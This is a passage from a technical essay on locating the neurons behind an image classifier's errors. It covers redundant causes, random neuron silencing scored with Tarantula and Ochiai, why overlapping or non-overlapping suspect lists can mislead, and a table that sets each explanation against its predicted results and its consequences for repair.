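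Halpern's 2015 definition treats minimal groups as causes and their members as parts of causes. Any four of the ten neurons form such a group, which gives 210 different causes of one error. For example, neurons 1 to 4 and neurons 5 to 8 are two causes with no neuron in common. Silencing either group corrects the error, and neither is more of a cause than the other.

Two lists of suspicious neurons can differ even when the errors behind them have the same causes. Suppose ten neurons contribute equally to two types of error, and chance decides which four reach the top of each list. The lists would share 1.6 neurons on average, and about 7 per cent of the time they would share none. Lists with no overlap can therefore result from a shared weakness, because more neurons can contribute to it than fit on a list.

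### Finding causes that stand in for each other

Researchers who silence neurons one at a time and look only at the predicted label will miss all ten. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is a systematic weakness of such experiments. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point and calls redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller, more cautiously, calls it common and adds that when several parts of a network push towards the same result, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Each of the ten neurons has such an effect. Silencing one reduces the lead from 1.0 to 0.7, which is easy to detect if the experiment records scores as well as labels.

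Some redundancy would not show up even in the scores. Suppose a pooling layer keeps only the largest number in a square, and two positions in that square both output 5. Silencing either one leaves the pooled value at 5, so both must be silenced to lower it.

Silencing random groups of neurons could reveal both kinds of redundancy. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) used a similar design on pixels in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*. They masked random pixels in 2,000 copies of an image, recorded whether the prediction changed, and computed scores such as Tarantula and Ochiai. The counts behind these scores come from an experiment, unlike those in an ordinary hit spectrum, because the pixels were masked at random.

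Applied to the ten neurons, the method would silence each neuron with a probability of one half and repeat this many times on the same image. The error remains in 25 per cent of the trials in which a given one of the ten stays on, and in 9 per cent of those in which it is silenced. If trials in which the error remains count as failures and unsilenced neurons count as active, each of the ten gets a Tarantula score of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a neuron with no effect. With enough trials, the scores would identify all ten neurons, although none is a but-for cause.

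It is unclear how often real misclassifications have interchangeable causes. Arachne's repairs suggest that some do, since changing different small sets of weights reduced the same type of error. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for small sets of pixels that were enough to produce a network's original prediction when everything else was masked. A single image could have several such sets. In all 15 classifiers they tested, the sets were larger on average for wrong predictions than for right ones. In one case, they averaged 12.2 per cent of the image for wrong predictions and 7.5 per cent for right ones. The evidence for a wrong answer may therefore be more spread out across the image, but this does not show that more neurons contribute to the answer.

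### Why a large overlap is not proof either

Two lists can also share most of their neurons when the errors have different causes. In the example from Chatterjee and colleagues, component 2 ranks in the top two both for all failures together and for tests 1 and 3, but only because it runs in every test. If 40 always-active neurons appear in both top-50 lists under Ochiai, the Jaccard index is at least 40/60, or 0.67, whatever caused the errors. The split-half check would not reveal this problem, since the same neurons also appear in the list from each half.

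Always-active neurons are easy to remove because their Tarantula score is exactly 0.5. Neurons that respond to blur or poor light are harder to remove. They may be more active on errors of every type because such images are hard to classify, even if silencing these neurons would not correct any of those errors.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most informative experiment would silence each list of neurons and measure the effect on both types of error. If silencing the neurons listed for cats mistaken for dogs corrects those errors but not lorries mistaken for cars, and the reverse holds for the other list, the two error types probably have separate causes. If silencing either list corrects both types, they share a cause despite the small overlap. As with single neurons, the experiment needs matched random neurons for comparison and a count of the correct answers that become wrong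 when each list is silenced.

The table gives what each explanation of a small overlap predicts. More than one may apply to the same network.

| Explanation | Split-half overlap | Effect of silencing | Consequence for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many narrow faults | High within each error type, low between types | Each list corrects mainly its own type of error | Repair each type separately, then check that the changes work together |
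| Noise | Low within each type as well as between types | Lists from two halves of the same errors have weak or inconsistent effects | Collect more errors before choosing which weights to change |
| Correlates | Can be high within each type | Neither list corrects more errors than matched random neurons | Changing these neurons is unlikely to help, so look for others by intervention |
| Redundancy | Low if the neurons are interchangeable, higher if each type favours some of them | Single neurons reduce the lead but rarely change the label; a large enough group from either list can correct both types | Several different repairs may work, so choose the one that breaks the fewest correct answers |
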